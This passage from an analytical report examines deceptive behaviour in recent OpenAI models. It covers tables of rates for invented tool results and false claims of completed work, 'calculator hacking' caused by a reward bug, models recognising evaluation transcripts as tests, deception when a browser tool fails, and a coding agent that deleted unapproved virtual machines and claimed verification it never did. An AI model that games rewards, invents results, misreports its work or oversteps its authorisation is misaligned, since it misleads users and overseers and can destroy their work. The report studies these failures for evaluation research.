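| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The rate of calculator hacking tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, months after OpenAI had identified the bug. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the samples contained about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The new model's training is one possible cause, but rates for many behaviours also drifted from week to week while the same model was in use, and OpenAI updated its system prompts during those periods.

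False claims about tool results also tripled and were about six times as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. They may matter more than calculator hacking to someone relying on a search agent, because an invented search result gives the user false grounds for trusting the answer, while a sum done in a browser can still be right.

All of these rates are low, partly because OpenAI calculates them over ChatGPT conversations of every kind, including many in which the model had no reason to use a tool. The rate per search could be much higher. The samples also leave out business accounts, the developer interface, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, and agents probably do much of their longest tool use in those settings. The percentages for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the earlier card come from different traffic and broader categories, so they can't be converted into these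 rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both increases and decreases in deceptive behaviour compared with GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports finding no calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version.

### How far to trust a simulated deployment

The result for GPT-5.6 is encouraging but weak, because the same kind of simulation had underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21 and wrongly predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate. OpenAI has since changed its software, and when it tested the new version by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. But finding no cases doesn't rule out a rare behavior. Even a perfect simulation of 100,000 responses would have only a 95% chance of including a behavior that occurs three times per 100,000.

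The error for GPT-5.4 came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues separated this effect from that of the choice of conversations by running GPT-5.4 on both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. Switching conversations never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors appeared when they compared simulated responses with real ones from the same model. They suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated responses differed from the software that serves real users.

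Tools make this problem harder. A developer can replay a user's message exactly, but a new model may send a query that the old one never sent, so there is no recorded result to return. In tests on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the missing tool results. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could also consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of online services. A search agent would probably need a similar archive of queries and results.

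Despite these problems, real conversations have an advantage over ordinary tests, which models can often recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it identified 99–100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from simulated deployments. A model that recognises a test might search more carefully than it does for a user. Short factual questions like those in the usual search benchmarks may well be easy to recognise too, though the researchers didn't test them.

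Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can use public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a set of chats that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 Thinking showed calculator hacking on these prompts about as often as in real use, so an outside group with a suitable grader could have found the behaviour. But across the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, which include calculator hacking, estimates from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as on the rest, probably because most of the chats are short and involve no tools.

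### When a tool fails or a task stalls

Reducing a model's deception in ordinary traffic may not reduce it when a tool breaks. For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI asked questions that required browsing and made every browser call return an error. GPT-5.1 Thinking responded deceptively 9.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 9.1%, although deception in ordinary traffic had fallen by nearly four fifths between the two models. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, but OpenAI considers some of those cases harmless attempts to do what the user asked.

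Search agents rewarded only for their final answers have a clear incentive to guess when the search engine is broken, because reporting the fault earns no more than a wrong guess. Xu and colleagues' penalty for giving no answer would strengthen this incentive.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent for its staff, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users would strongly object to, though it still did so rarely. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

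An agent that only searches and reads can't delete anyone's files, so a bonus for persistence like LexiHorizon's is less risky for such an agent. The research draft is closer to what a search agent does, because a search agent could also report a finding it never made after a long, unsuccessful search.

### What developers leave out

OpenAI publishes detailed measurements of how its models behave but very little about the rewards used to train them. The training sections of its system cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 state in a few sentences that the models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. These sections don't list reward terms or weights, or report any experiments that remove a term.

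This limits what outsiders can learn from the calculator case. Qian and colleagues published their formula, so readers can see that removing one threshold was enough to make their agent copy its plan. OpenAI's readers know that a bug rewarded superficial tool use, but not whether the reward was a bonus per call or a judge's preference, how large it was, or whether it applied to wrong answers. They also can't tell whether GPT-5.4's higher rate came from a remnant of the same bug, a new reward with a similar flaw, or training data that earlier models had helped produce, and each cause would need a different fix.
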